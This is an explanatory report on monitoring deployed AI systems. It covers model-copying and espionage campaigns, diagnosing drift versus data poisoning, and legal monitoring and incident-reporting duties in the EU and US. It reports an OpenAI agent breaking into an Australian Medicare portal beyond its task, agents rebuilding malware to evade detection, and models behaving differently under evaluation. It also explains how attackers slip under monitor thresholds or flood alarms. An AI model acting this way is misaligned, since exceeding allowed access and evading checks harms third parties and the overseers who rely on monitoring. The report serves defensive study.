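Simple predictive models are even easier to copy. A credit score that adds up 20 weighted features and a constant has 21 unknown numbers. If the bank returns exact scores, 21 well-chosen applications are enough to solve for those numbers, which is too few to set off a volume alarm. Returning only "approved" or "refused" makes copying slower.

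Copying a large language model takes far more queries. Anthropic first disclosed large-scale copying of Claude in February 2026, and in September it accused seven Chinese laboratories of further campaigns. It attributes the largest campaign it has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. Anthropic says OpenAI has drawn attention to the problem since early 2025 and Google has also published on it.

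Anthropic's figures for four of the campaigns, averaged per account per day, show why a per-account limit would have missed much of this.

| Laboratory accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
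| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A lawyer could easily send more than six requests a day. Shared patterns across the accounts revealed the campaigns. Alibaba's operators, for instance, allegedly inserted the same fixed instruction into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Their accounts also used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses.

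When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts and act against all the accounts together. It also uses classifiers trained to recognise copying, shows a summary in place of Claude's full reasoning, and can require customers it suspects to prove their identity.

Anthropic says the same investigation found that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The forwarded material included internal documents and working passwords. Those customers had no way of knowing that a third company was receiving their data.

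These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) both report them as such. Anthropic can count exchanges and accounts directly, but its conclusions about who controlled the accounts and how the answers were used are harder for outsiders to check.

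### Espionage and automated attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025, disclosed that November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic used the more cautious phrase "suspected state-sponsored" and said the same methods had since spread to criminals and lone individuals.

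In most of the newer cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. In one Chinese operation against about 50 organisations, a lead agent divided the work among many others and saved stolen passwords for later sessions. A Russian group had agents check whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. A classifier given only one of those programming requests might classify it as ordinary software repair, but the repeated cycle of detection and rebuilding is much more suspicious.

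Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The high-risk accounts differed from the rest in how they orchestrated the work, and no longer in technical skill. Anthropic has since extended its probes to look for the high-risk behaviour it found.

Automated misuse gives a monitor more evidence, because agents send many requests, but less time to act. One attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that reviews accounts overnight would have found that attack after it was over.

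### How the cases came to light

Checks on single requests and checks across many requests often work together. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but investigators looked further because the work would take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

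A tip from outside investigators led Anthropic to another account, which was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In two cases involving toxins, the biology classifier let most of the work through by design. It targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in such work and that developers also need to verify users and retain some data. This is plausible, but it also favours giving developers more access to customers' data, which high-trust operators have good reasons to limit.

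Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found and do not represent typical misuse. The cases show that these kinds of misuse happen and that a developer can sometimes detect them. Readers cannot calculate a detection rate from them, because a developer cannot list the operations it missed. The cases are also a poor guide to what a hospital or bank should expect from its own staff.

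Outside sources support some of the cases. Microsoft independently described the method that the Russian group used to attack hotel guests through their Wi-Fi, and the investigators who sent the tip about the radio station had published their own findings on it. Another of Anthropic's results may be more useful for judging false alarms. The company searched 30 days of activity that it had linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

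## Telling drift, poisoning and attack apart, and responding

A drift alarm or a fall in accuracy can have several causes. If a bank's fraud model starts missing more fraud, customers may be shopping differently for the holidays, a data feed may have broken, or a new version of the model may be worse. Someone may also have poisoned the retraining data, or criminals may have found payments that the model does not recognise as fraud. Each cause needs a different response. Retraining on recent data could help against new criminal methods, but it could make poisoning worse.

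### Evidence that separates the causes

| Cause | Onset | Affected segment | Match with a software change | Older model on the same cases | Origin of recent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal change | Gradual, at a similar time each year | Broad, such as travel or gifts | None | Also misses them | Usual sources |
| Broken data feed | Sudden | Every payment that uses the feed | Often, at the bank or a supplier | Also misses them until someone repairs the inputs | One source has missing, zero or repeated values |
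| New model version | Sudden, on release | Any | Yes | Catches them | Usual sources |
| Poisoned retraining data | Sudden, after a retraining | Usually narrow | Yes, the retraining | Catches them if it predates the poison | Many new records from a few linked accounts |
| Evasion by criminals | Sudden, or gradual as a trick spreads | Narrow, such as one type of merchant | None | Usually misses them too | Usual sources, but the frauds share devices or merchants |

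The bank has to plot each fraud by payment date to see the onset clearly. Customers may take weeks to report a fraud, so a chart by report date makes a sudden failure look gradual.

A failure that starts on the same day as a software change is weaker evidence that the change caused it than it seems. If the bank changes its software on ten days of every month, an unrelated failure has about a one-in-three chance of starting on one of those days. Causes can also coincide, since criminals may well choose the busiest shopping week to try a new method.

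### From alarm to finding

Suppose the bank retrains its model on the first of each month, and the model normally flags 80% of card fraud. It flagged only 700 of the 1,000 confirmed frauds from the second week of June. Chance alone would almost never produce a drop that large.

The investigators first divide the frauds by type of purchase. The model flagged 30 of the 150 frauds involving online gift cards, compared with the usual 120, and 670 of the other 850, compared with the usual 680. Gift cards account for 90 of the 100 extra misses. A daily chart shows that detection fell on 2 June, the day after a retraining. There was no such fall the previous June and the data feeds are complete, so a seasonal change and a broken feed now look unlikely. However, criminals could have started a new kind of gift-card fraud that week by coincidence.

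Next, the bank replays the same payments through the saved May model. It must use the inputs exactly as they were at the time of each payment. If the software recalculates "frauds on this account in the past year" today, the number will include the fraud under investigation, and any model will look good. The bank must also set both models to flag the same share of all payments, because a model can catch more fraud by flagging more payments.

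| Frauds caught | June model | May model | June model retrained without suspect purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards (150) | 30 | 115 | 113 |
| Other (850) | 670 | 672 | 671 |

The replay has to include the frauds that the June model caught. If the bank replayed only the 300 that the June model missed, that model would score zero, and an equally good model with slightly different weaknesses would look better.

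The May model caught 115 of the frauds, which suggests that retraining caused the failure. But the June model would also miss more fraud than the May model if criminals had tested their payments against it, so the investigators compare the two training sets. June's contains 6,000 extra gift-card purchases, labelled legitimate, from 300 new accounts at the same four merchants. When the bank retrains the June model without them, the model catches 113 gift-card frauds. As a control, the bank instead removes 6,000 other gift-card purchases at random, and the model catches 31. If repeated runs give similar results, the purchases from the new accounts caused the failure.

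The bank still has to establish intent, because a merchant's promotion could also attract 300 new customers who buy gift cards. If most of the 300 accounts share a few devices with accounts later used for fraud, deliberate poisoning is far more likely.

The same approach works for a language model if investigators change one thing at a time. A hospital whose assistant gives a wrong dose can rerun the question with the old model and the new documents, then with the new model and the old documents. If the error appears only with the new documents, the retrieval store is the likely source. The hospital needs to run each combination several times and have a saved copy of the store. If it rents the model, the developer may already have withdrawn the old version.

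### How attackers can exploit the monitor

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can stay below its threshold. Suppose the bank tracks the average size of approved gift-card purchases, compares each week with the last, and raises an alarm at a 5% change. An attacker who pushes the average up by 2% a week never triggers the alarm, but after 26 weeks the average has risen by 1.02²⁶ − 1 ≈ 67%. If the bank instead compared each week with a fixed baseline, the change would reach 4.04% in week 2 and 6.12% in week 3, which would trigger the alarm.

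But fixed baselines go out of date. If prices rise by 3% a year, the average will cross the 5% line after about 20 months even without an attack. The bank can run both comparisons and have a person check each new baseline against the old one before approving it.

A cumulative sum is a compromise. Each week the monitor adds the latest percentage change to a running total and subtracts an allowance for normal growth:

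*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *changeₜ* − *allowance*)

With an allowance of 0.5 points and an alarm above 5, the 2% attack adds 1.5 points a week and triggers the alarm in week 4. An attacker who knows the allowance can still raise the average by 0.5% a week undetected, but that adds up to only about 14% over 26 weeks.

Attackers can also set off more alarms than staff can read. Suppose the bank's staff can read 100 alarms a day and normally receive 60. An attacker sends odd but harmless payments that set off 940 more. If the staff pick alarms at random, they will read only about one in ten of the usual 60. They may also raise the alarm threshold to stop the flood, which could help the attacker even more. It is safer to group alarms that share a device, account or merchant, so that the 940 become a few cases, and to investigate the flood itself as a possible attack.

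An intruder who gets into the bank's systems may be able to alter the logs. One protection is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does, and each log entry gets a code that also depends on the one before:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *entryᵢ*)

Altering one entry changes every later code. An intruder with full control could recompute them all, so the bank should regularly copy the latest code to a system the intruder cannot reach. The chain does not reveal entries that were false from the start or are missing because the software never wrote them. Comparing the logs with an outside record, such as the card network's list of payments, can reveal both.

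### Why automatic retraining can make poisoning worse

A bank could set its system to retrain whenever a drift alarm goes off. Like the retraining after each detected shift that was tested on the Toronto hospital records, this assumes that the recent data are correctly labelled and have not been tampered with.

Suppose the bank labels a payment legitimate unless someone has identified it as fraud by the next retraining, and most customers' reports arrive later than that. Frauds that the model flags are then labeled correctly in the training data, while most of those it misses are labeled legitimate. At a detection rate of 80%, up to 20% of recent frauds get the wrong label. In the gift-card segment, where poisoning has cut the detection rate to 20%, up to 80% get the wrong label. The next model learns from those labels that gift-card fraud is normal, so it misses more of it and makes the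 labels for the following model even worse. An attacker might deliberately set off a drift alarm to get poisoned payments into the training data sooner.

The bank can break this cycle by holding back new data until most reports have arrived, limiting how much any group of linked accounts can contribute, and comparing each new model with the old one on a protected set of test cases. A person should approve the replacement. However, a bank that waits 60 days for labels will also learn about new kinds of fraud 60 days late.

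### Responding in order

Official guidance covers part of the response. In January 2025 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between CISA and industry, published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with it. The playbook focuses more on sharing information than on repairing models, so operators need their own repair plan. Participants in the NIST workshops a few months later repeatedly asked for more guidance on incident monitoring. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared incident information among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

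A workable order for the bank or a hospital is:

1. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the logs, the model, its settings, its inputs and its training data or retrieval store to somewhere the affected system cannot write. Suspend automatic deletion and retraining. This comes first because a rollback can destroy evidence, but nobody should wait for a long copy to finish while a model is giving wrong doses.
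2. **Limit use or fall back to people.** The bank could send large gift-card payments to reviewers and leave the model running for everything else. If there are 2,000 such payments a day and each takes three minutes, that is 100 hours of work, or about 13 full-time reviewers. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alarm needs nurses who still know how to screen patients without it.
3. **Roll back the model or the data.** Restore the latest version that passes a test on the failed cases. The most recent backup may not pass, because the poisoning could have started earlier. Remove the poisoned records from the stored training data too, or the next retraining will bring the problem back.
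4. **Find affected decisions.** The bank can rerun every payment since 2 June through the restored model and review those on which the two models disagree, including payments that the June model wrongly refused. A hospital can search for every answer that cited a poisoned letter, and for notes that staff or agents wrote from those answers.
5. **Notify.** Tell the people affected, the developer or cloud host and the authorities, some of them within deadlines set by law. An early notice can state what the organisation knows, what it is still checking and when it will send an update.
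6. **Re-test before return.** Test the repaired model on the failed cases and on fresh ones that the repair team has not used, then run it silently beside the fallback. Tests of a language model should resemble real work, because some models can detect an evaluation, as Rao and colleagues point out, and may behave differently in one.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running an experimental model without its full safeguards during internal training and evaluation. The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI says the model was supposed to use published statistics.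 Instead, it got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

The agent did what an intruder would do, though the case was neither drift nor poisoning and nobody has reported a human attacker. The agency that ran the portal needed the same information as after any other break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages released in parliament.

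| Australian time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
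| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told |

OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for nearly eight of the 12 weeks before the email. It found the incident only after its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July and it began searching records of "billions" of earlier runs. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

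OpenAI attributed the remaining four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a poor reason to withhold a private warning, because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it in the meantime. Evidence can also be lost during a delay. A website that kept its logs for 60 days would still have had the record on 12 August, but not on 10 September.

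The notice was also inaccurate, despite the extra time. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as quoted by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In that statement, OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

The agency's own procedures added to the delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, a minister acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. Organisations that run sensitive systems should therefore give developers a contact who can respond at any hour, and developers should confirm that someone has read their warnings.

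Tom's Hardware also notes that OpenAI published six reports of model misalignment on 16 September without mentioning Medicare. OpenAI's reporting framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". An unfixed flaw can be a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay privately warning the organisation that has to fix it.

OpenAI has since changed its approach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it was better to inform "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company has also added real-time alarms for unauthorised internet activity during training. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that these changes allowed it to alert the state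 of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. In November Australia announced plans to require rapid notification of such incidents, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

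## Legal duties of developers and operators to monitor

Whether an organisation must monitor an AI system, and how quickly it must report a failure, depends on where and how it uses the system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives separate duties to the developer and the operator. The United States has no federal equivalent, but it has separate rules for federal agencies and medical devices, and guidance for banks.

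### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. The credit-scoring entry leaves out fraud detection, so a bank's loan model is high-risk but its fraud model normally is not. Annex I covers regulated products, so a sepsis alarm would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

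Under Article 12, the developer must build the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and support later monitoring by the developer and the operator. The article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, a developer could record the time of each alarm without the laboratory values behind it, and a regulator would have to judge whether that was enough. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

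The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the operator's duties in full. An operator must assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use". The developer writes those instructions, and vague ones are likely to lead to weak monitoring. An operator that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and representative, which in practice means checking for some kinds of drift.

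What the operator must do next depends on what it finds:

- **Information about performance:** pass it to the developer where relevant. The article sets no deadline.
- **A risk that arises even when staff follow the instructions:** tell the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, without undue delay. The operator must also suspend use of the system.
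- **A serious incident:** tell the developer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the operator cannot reach the developer, it takes on the developer's duty to report.

Operators must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for the bank in the earlier example, which needs three years to learn how all its loans turned out. But data protection law may require earlier deletion. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. They also meet the AI Act's monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

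Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The data may come from operators or other sources. The original Act would have imposed a standard template for the plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, so that developers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance and template are due by 2 September 2027.

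### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

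The developer must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) notes that the outer limits range from two to 15 days:

- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The first report can be incomplete. The developer must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This supports preserving evidence before repairing a system.

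The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reports of serious incidents as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. One developer's reports may reveal a pattern that no single hospital could see. But someone must first connect a harm to the AI, which is hard when a model has become only slightly less accurate.

Under the Omnibus, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, such as a recruitment tool, reports incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. Regulated products such as medical devices are among the exceptions. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If a Spanish employer used an Irish company's recruitment tool, the AI Office would inform the Irish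 authority, and the Spanish authority would depend on the employer's own report to learn of the incident.

Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, have separate duties. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI had documented its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August 2026. A five-day limit would therefore have required a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal. But that report would have gone to a regulator, and Services Australia might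 still have had to wait for a warning.

### When the EU duties start

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

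The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26 on logs and the operator's duties. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73 on the developer's monitoring and incident reports.

| Article | Duty | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | Developer: build in logging and keep logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
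| 26 | Operator: monitor, inform, suspend use and keep logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 72 and 73 | Developer: monitor and report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading |

Published accounts differ on the last row. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 for incident reports. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both articles as applying to most Annex I products from that date. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports.

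The original Act delayed all the duties for Annex I products until August 2027. The Omnibus replaced that clause with a narrower one. Read literally, the new clause would have made Articles 72 and 73 apply to those products a year earlier, which is odd because the Omnibus was meant to give companies more time.

The later dates are probably the better guide to when these duties apply in practice. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is one of the postponed provisions. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer could therefore argue that it has no duties under either article for its current system. A regulator could answer that lawmakers listed the provisions they wanted to postpone and left these two out. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a developer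 that learns of a serious incident would be wise to report it.

The exemption for older systems could matter more than the dates because it covers a whole type and model. A developer that sells one unit of a sepsis alarm before August 2028 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For other systems, the exemption gives developers a reason to avoid significant changes, including those that would correct for drift. Retraining could count as a significant change if the developer had not planned for it.

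The Commission may also reduce some duties for Annex I products. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection and can replace parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. This could affect the logging rules for medical devices, but it cannot remove the operator's duties in Article 26 or the developer's in Articles 72 and 73.

### US federal agencies

Rao and colleagues attribute the continuous-monitoring requirements for US federal agencies to memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A model that helps decide who receives a public benefit would typically qualify.

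Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place. They must test high-impact AI before use, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards. Monitoring includes periodic human review, and agencies should design the monitoring to detect changes in the system, its data and the setting where people use it. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices for a high-impact system must stop using it until it can, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

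These duties fall on the agency as operator, and a developer has to help only if its contract requires it. The memorandum sets no deadline for reporting an AI incident and no minimum period for keeping a model's logs, although general rules on federal records and cybersecurity still apply. It also excludes national security systems, so it does not cover AI used on classified intelligence.

### Medical devices in the United States

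The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a change to a medical device if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement discourages developers from updating a model that has drifted. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

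For example, the developer of a sepsis alarm could plan to retrain it every year on data from recent patients and release each new version only if it catches at least 80% of cases in a protected test set. The developer could then make these updates without a new application. To add an input the plan did not cover, such as doctors' notes, it would need to check whether the change required another review. A plan makes it easier to correct for drift, but it is optional.

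Hospitals and manufacturers must report incidents involving medical devices. A hospital has ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to, both to the FDA and to the manufacturer, and the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer. The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must keep their files on these events for two years, and manufacturers must keep theirs for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. These periods apply to incident files, so they do not guarantee that anyone will keep the model's routine logs.

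No general rule requires developers to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy after sale. This may help explain why so few of the AI healthcare tools in the review that Dolin and colleagues cite had a surveillance plan. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how developers and hospitals measure performance in real use, how they detect drift and what should prompt them to act, but the request created no duties. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for manufacturers have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that gives them a general duty to gather and learn from feedback after production but doesn't specify how to measure a model's accuracy.

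### Banks in the United States

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank regulator, issued SR 11-7, which became the main US guidance on banks' models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

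Under the new guidance, SR 26-2, a bank should check whether each model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change, and compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. If performance falls outside the limits the bank has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Independent experts should have enough standing in the bank to challenge the model and get it changed. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the frequency depend on the model's importance and the available data.

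The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance sets no deadline for telling a regulator that a model has failed, and no period for keeping logs. A separate rule from 2021 gives banks 36 hours to notify their regulator after determining that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their operations. That rule might cover an attack on a fraud model, but it would not cover a gradual loss of accuracy.

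For purchased models, SR 26-2 acknowledges that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods, but the bank should still validate the model, monitor it and compare its results with outcomes. SR 11-7 had also told banks to expect suppliers to monitor their own models and disclose the results to customers. SR 26-2's section on purchased models drops that expectation, which weakens a bank's position when it asks a supplier for evidence.

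Generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore gives a bank detailed advice on monitoring its credit-scoring model but none on monitoring an assistant that drafts loan decisions. The bank should apply its general risk management to such tools. The regulators promised in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask for public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

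### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who monitors | What triggers a report | To whom | How fast | Minimum period for records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, operator | Operator, following the developer's instructions | Risk or serious incident | Developer and national authority | Risk: without undue delay; incident: immediately | Logs: six months |
| EU AI Act, developer | Developer, under a written plan | Serious incident | National authority or AI Office | Two, ten or 15 days at most | Logs: six months |
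| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Agency | No incident trigger | No set recipient | No deadline | None in the memorandum |
| US medical devices, hospital | No general duty to measure accuracy | Death or serious injury | Manufacturer, and FDA for deaths | Ten working days | Incident files: two years |
| US medical devices, developer | Developer, through feedback and complaints | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days, or five working days if urgent | Incident files: two years or the device's expected life |
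| US banks, SR 26-2 | Bank, including for purchased models | No incident trigger | No set recipient | No deadline | None in the guidance |

The fixed deadlines for reporting AI and device incidents generally start when an organisation becomes aware of the event. An organisation that monitors badly may therefore meet every deadline and still report months after the harm began. The EU tries to prevent this by making monitoring a duty, but this works only if the necessary information reaches the right party.

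### A sepsis alarm in an EU hospital

Suppose that in 2029 an EU hospital starts using a newly designed sepsis alarm that runs on the developer's servers. About 50 of its patients develop sepsis each month. The alarm normally catches 40 of them and raises 160 false alarms. In March the hospital's laboratory changes the units of one blood test, and the alarm catches only 30.

If the number of false alarms stays the same, the developer sees 190 alarms instead of 200, which is well within normal variation. Once doctors have reviewed the charts, the hospital sees 20 missed patients instead of 10. If the alarm still worked as before, that many misses would occur by chance in only about one month in a thousand. The hospital therefore has strong evidence of a failure, but the developer has the input logs that could reveal the cause.

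The Act does not ensure that anyone matches the alarms with the diagnoses. The hospital must keep only the logs under its control, which might be just a list of alarms. The diagnoses are in its medical records, which are not logs of the AI system. Article 72 requires the developer to analyse data that operators "may" provide, and Article 26 requires the hospital to inform the developer "where relevant". Neither article requires the hospital to send outcomes every month or sets a format for them, and confidentiality law may limit what it can send.

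The developer could close much of this gap by asking, in the instructions for use, for monthly counts of alarms, confirmed sepsis cases and missed cases. These counts would include no patient names and would have revealed the failure in March. The hospital would still have to pay for the chart reviews. Helsedirektoratet recommends that hospitals periodically validate a system against clinical data and test each new version on a fixed dataset. The fixed dataset would not have caught this failure, because its blood tests would still be in the old units. Helsedirektoratet also recommends regular security tests, even when nobody has knowingly changed the system, because they may reveal unauthorised changes.

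Once the hospital has reason to believe that the alarm presents a risk, it must inform the developer and the authority and suspend use. But switching the alarm off removes 30 correct warnings a month, so patients could be worse off unless nurses take over the screening. The hospital has some room for judgement, because the legal definition of risk excludes potential harm that is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, but a regulator might later disagree with its decision.

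Suppose one of the 20 missed patients died. The hospital must tell the developer immediately after identifying a serious incident. Because the alarm is a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The developer instead reports the death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, within ten days of learning of the incident. If the hospital discusses missed cases only at a quarterly meeting, those ten days may not begin until months after the death.

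The cause of the death may also be unclear. A working alarm would have missed about ten of the 50 patients, and the hospital cannot tell from its records whether this patient would have been among them. The developer could find out by rerunning the patient's data with the correct units. But if the hospital raises the case seven months later, the developer may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

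If the hospital builds its own emergency triage tool on a rented language model, it counts as the developer of a high-risk system and takes on the developer's duties as well as the operator's. The Omnibus requires the hospital to have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. If someone else turns a company's existing AI system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus also requires that company to explain known failures and provide access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that did so anyway would see the patients' outcomes and bear the legal responsibility, but might be unable to find out why the model had started to fail.

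## How hosting arrangements divide the monitoring work

A hospital can be legally responsible for a triage tool but lack the records that would explain the tool's failures, because some of those records exist only on the machines that run the model. The hospital might reach the model through the developer's interface or a cloud host, run a downloaded model itself, or work on a network with no outside connection. In each case, the hospital is normally the only party that learns what happened to the patient.

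### The developer's own interface

When an operator sends prompts directly to the developer's API, the developer's servers process every input, activation and output. The developer can run classifiers and probes on the traffic and compare accounts. But it sees only the parts of the operator's retrieval store that the software puts into prompts, and does not see whether a pharmacist later corrected the answer.

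Contracts determine how much of the monitoring work the developer keeps. By default, OpenAI holds logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs, but they then become "responsible for ensuring their users abide by OpenAI's policies" and must comply with any legal requirements on moderation and reporting. OpenAI still has account and usage data, so it could notice that a hospital's traffic had tripled overnight, but it would have more trouble finding out why. If the hospital has no checks of its own, nobody may be looking for misuse that builds up over many requests.

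Both parties miss some uses of AI. A participant in the NIST workshops described the problem of "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices. If a nurse pastes a patient's notes into a private chatbot account, the hospital's logs don't record it and the developer sees what looks like an ordinary consumer.

### A cloud host

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the models run in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and the models' developers cannot access. AWS could therefore capture activations, but a developer would need AWS to run any probe there. Developers still receive some operational information, since Anthropic could report what share of Bedrock requests its 2025 routing fault affected.

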